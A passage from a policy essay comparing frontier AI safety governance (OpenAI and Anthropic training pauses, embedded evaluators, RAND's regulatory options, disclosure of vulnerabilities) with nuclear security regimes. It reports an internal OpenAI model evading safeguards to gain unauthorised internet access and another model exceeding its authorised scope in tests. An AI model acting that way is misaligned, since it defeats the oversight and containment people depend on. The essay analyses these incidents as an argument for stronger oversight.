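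An evaluator inside the company could notice a cancelled test or a relaxed rule within days. But the evaluators are there at the invitation of the two companies, so the companies could limit the evaluators' access or send them away. An evaluator who finds a problem also cannot order a halt. In his November essay, Amodei asked Congress to require embedded evaluators at all frontier companies and to let regulators block dangerous training, internal use and releases. He said self-regulation was not enough because one company that refused to comply could endanger the public.

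### OpenAI's temporary restrictions

OpenAI restricted its models several times in 2026, when it judged that its normal safeguards were or might be insufficient. These restrictions resemble compensatory measures, but each reduces only some of the dangers.

| Restriction | Danger it mainly reduces | Danger that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Limited access to GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities | Misuse by customers | Weight theft and harmful action inside the company |
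| Pauses in training | Harmful action by a model during training | Theft of existing weights and misuse of released models |
| Withheld release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Misuse and harmful action by the public version | Weight theft and harmful action during internal use |

After OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached its Critical cyber threshold, it limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported on 1 September. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced cyber requests. This is like keeping a vault in use but letting fewer people in, and it makes sense if the testers are trustworthy and the refusals hold. These restrictions don't prevent theft of the weights, so OpenAI also needed stronger security around them.

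OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that in August the company stopped deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. The company paused again in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, the second pause covered training and evaluation of most of its capable models and put the company at a competitive disadvantage.

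Stopping the activity is a more reliable compensatory measure than adding a weaker safeguard, because a model that is not running cannot take harmful action. The rule against live internet access that OpenAI described in November looks more like a corrective action, since it changes how training works after a pause ends. The nuclear sequence would also have required an outside authority to agree on a deadline and approve the correction. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, which left both the timing and the approval to the company.

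OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October but withheld it. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's decision resembled a regulator's refusal of a licence, except that OpenAI was also the applicant. Withholding the release protected customers and the people their agents might have affected. But employees who continued to work with such a model would still be exposed to its tendency to exceed its authority, and would need containment suited to it.

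### Anthropic's weaker pause commitment and later delay

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3 dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, and had made the change to avoid slowing its development. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the result could be less safe.

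The argument for making a pause depend on competitors has some force, because a pause by one company does not remove the danger if a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards a month later. But such a condition stops constraining developers when the race is close. If two developers are three weeks apart, neither has a significant lead, and both can continue with safeguards that neither considers adequate. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let a whole industry weaken its standards over time. A nuclear operator with a broken vault cannot keep its licence by showing that a competitor's vault is also broken, because the same authority can close both.

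Nine months later, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, although no rule required it to. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company had decided to require better alignment and security than it then had. No incident prompted the decision. Dozens of technical staff moved from capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were to follow. The company said it had fixed over 18,000 internal security problems and now trained sensitive models on isolated computers, which makes their weights harder to steal.

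Of the pauses in 2026, this delay is the most similar to nuclear licensing, because Anthropic was improving the protection before the new model existed. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The delay was partial because smaller internal research projects continued, which Amodei acknowledged would make up for some of the lost time.

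The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that outsiders cannot verify the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough to resume. The post also points out that Anthropic released other new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. It concedes that some delay probably occurred, because the company had mentioned one of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. An independent authority could verify such a delay if the company gave it the planned date and the conditions for resuming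 in advance.

The same post criticises the 14-day wait. The rule exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and Anthropic decides what counts as such work. A project to make a model better at finding flaws in code, for instance, could be safety research or capabilities research. Amodei presented both measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, and asked Congress for a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days for all frontier companies, which an agency could extend. This wait would cover only models much more capable than earlier ones, so somebody would also have to decide how large an improvement would trigger it.

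OpenAI also wants common standards, so that a company that takes longer over safety does not fall behind one that hurries. This concern is the strongest practical argument for an outside authority, because a legal pause would delay every company it covers by the same amount. Foreign developers beyond the law's jurisdiction could continue, though.

### What RAND learned from other industries

Mitch and colleagues at RAND studied nuclear, chemical, health care and other regimes, and found that the founders of all of them believed market forces alone would not produce adequate security. A company pays the full cost of a security measure, but other people may bear much of the harm if security fails. The regimes therefore use rewards and penalties to make investing in protection worthwhile.

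They identified four elements that a regime needs: a capable organisation to lead it, security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. If any of these is weak, companies leave more gaps in their safeguards. Most state AI laws, for example, have reporting requirements and penalties, but few have an agency with enough experts to test a developer's claims.

Penalties also have to be scaled to the company. Suppose a developer with annual turnover of $50 billion could gain $300 million by skipping a required safeguard. A single fine of $1 million would not deter it even if officials were certain to notice. A fine of 3 percent of turnover would be $1.5 billion, which would outweigh the gain if the chance of being fined were above 20 percent. Suspension could be a stronger threat than either fine, because the company would also lose its lead.

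RAND set out four ways to govern the security of frontier AI, and judged them as follows.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | High | High | High |
| Authorisation to sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification led by industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | None imposed |

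The first approach follows the nuclear sequence closely. A developer would register its model, receive a tier and submit a security plan. Officials would review and approve the plan, inspect the company and run their own attacks on its systems. If protection fell short, they could require a corrective action plan, impose rising penalties and suspend operations. RAND expects this approach to be the only one with a good chance of stopping hostile states, but also the most expensive. It could burden small firms and slow innovation.

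Selling to the federal government is a weaker incentive, because a developer that finds the requirements too strict can give up those sales. Industry certification depends mainly on reputation, so its organisers may keep the standards low to attract members. But companies understand how their systems work, and they may take rules more seriously if they helped write them. The NRC's dispute with GAO over the design basis threat shows the risk of consulting companies on rules they will have to pay for.

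RAND advises governments to choose an approach according to how much harm they think AI could cause and how far they trust market incentives. If they expect catastrophic harm, strict government standards may be justified. The ratings are expert judgments about proposed systems, so they are better for comparing the approaches than for predicting how well any of them would work.

The White House accord resembles the two lighter approaches because it has no legal penalties. Developers now want something stronger. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported on 2 December that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on the same day. The requests do not settle what those limits should be. Large companies can afford compliance more easily than small rivals, although Amodei proposes to exempt smaller developers.

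RAND would place the new regulator within the US Department of Commerce. The department's standards experts could give it technical support, but the department also promotes American business. An agency with its own budget and leadership would be closer to nuclear practice.

### Secrecy and public evidence

A journalist cannot read a nuclear site's security plan to judge whether its guards would stop an attack. Under paragraphs 3.53 to 3.55 of the IAEA recommendations, the state specifies which details of physical protection operators must keep secret. Operators share these details only with trustworthy people who need them for their work. They protect information about vulnerabilities especially strictly, and the state can punish people who disclose it. Strengthening a wall may take months, and a published weakness would help attackers until the work was finished.

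This secrecy is easier to accept because the competent authority can see the information withheld from the public. Most AI developers have no such authority over them, so researchers and citizens ask the companies to publish their evidence. If a developer were as secretive about its red-team results as a nuclear operator is about its security, outsiders might be unable to tell a strong safeguard from a weak one. But full publication would give attackers working jailbreaks and a description of the network that holds the weights.

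A developer should consider how long a weakness will last when deciding when to disclose it. If engineers can block a jailbreak within two days, they can publish it afterwards so that other companies can test their models against it. A flaw in the building that houses the weights may take a year to fix, and the developer should keep it secret until then, as a nuclear site would. The developer should still report the flaw immediately to an authority or embedded evaluator, because otherwise secrecy could hide a failure to fix it.

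Developers can also publish results without publishing methods. A public summary of a red-team test, for example, can leave out the prompts that worked. A company that pauses could state the general reason, the start date and the standard it must meet before resuming, while an evaluator checks the details confidentially. Anthropic partly followed this approach when it published a redacted version of its August 2026 Risk Report. Redaction works better if someone independent confirms that the company removed only what would help an attacker, not what was merely embarrassing.

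Companies may hesitate to tell competitors about their weaknesses. The IAEA lets states share experience of physical protection without being named, for example at workshops. A similar body for AI could warn every developer about a new attack without revealing where it first succeeded. Such warnings would be most useful for attacks that work on several companies' models.

A confidentiality rule that punishes every disclosure would also punish employees who report neglect, and so protect careless companies. New York's attorney general already encourages AI workers to report wrongdoing to her office. A secrecy rule could keep that route open by letting employees give officials any security information, including unrepaired vulnerabilities, but not publish it.
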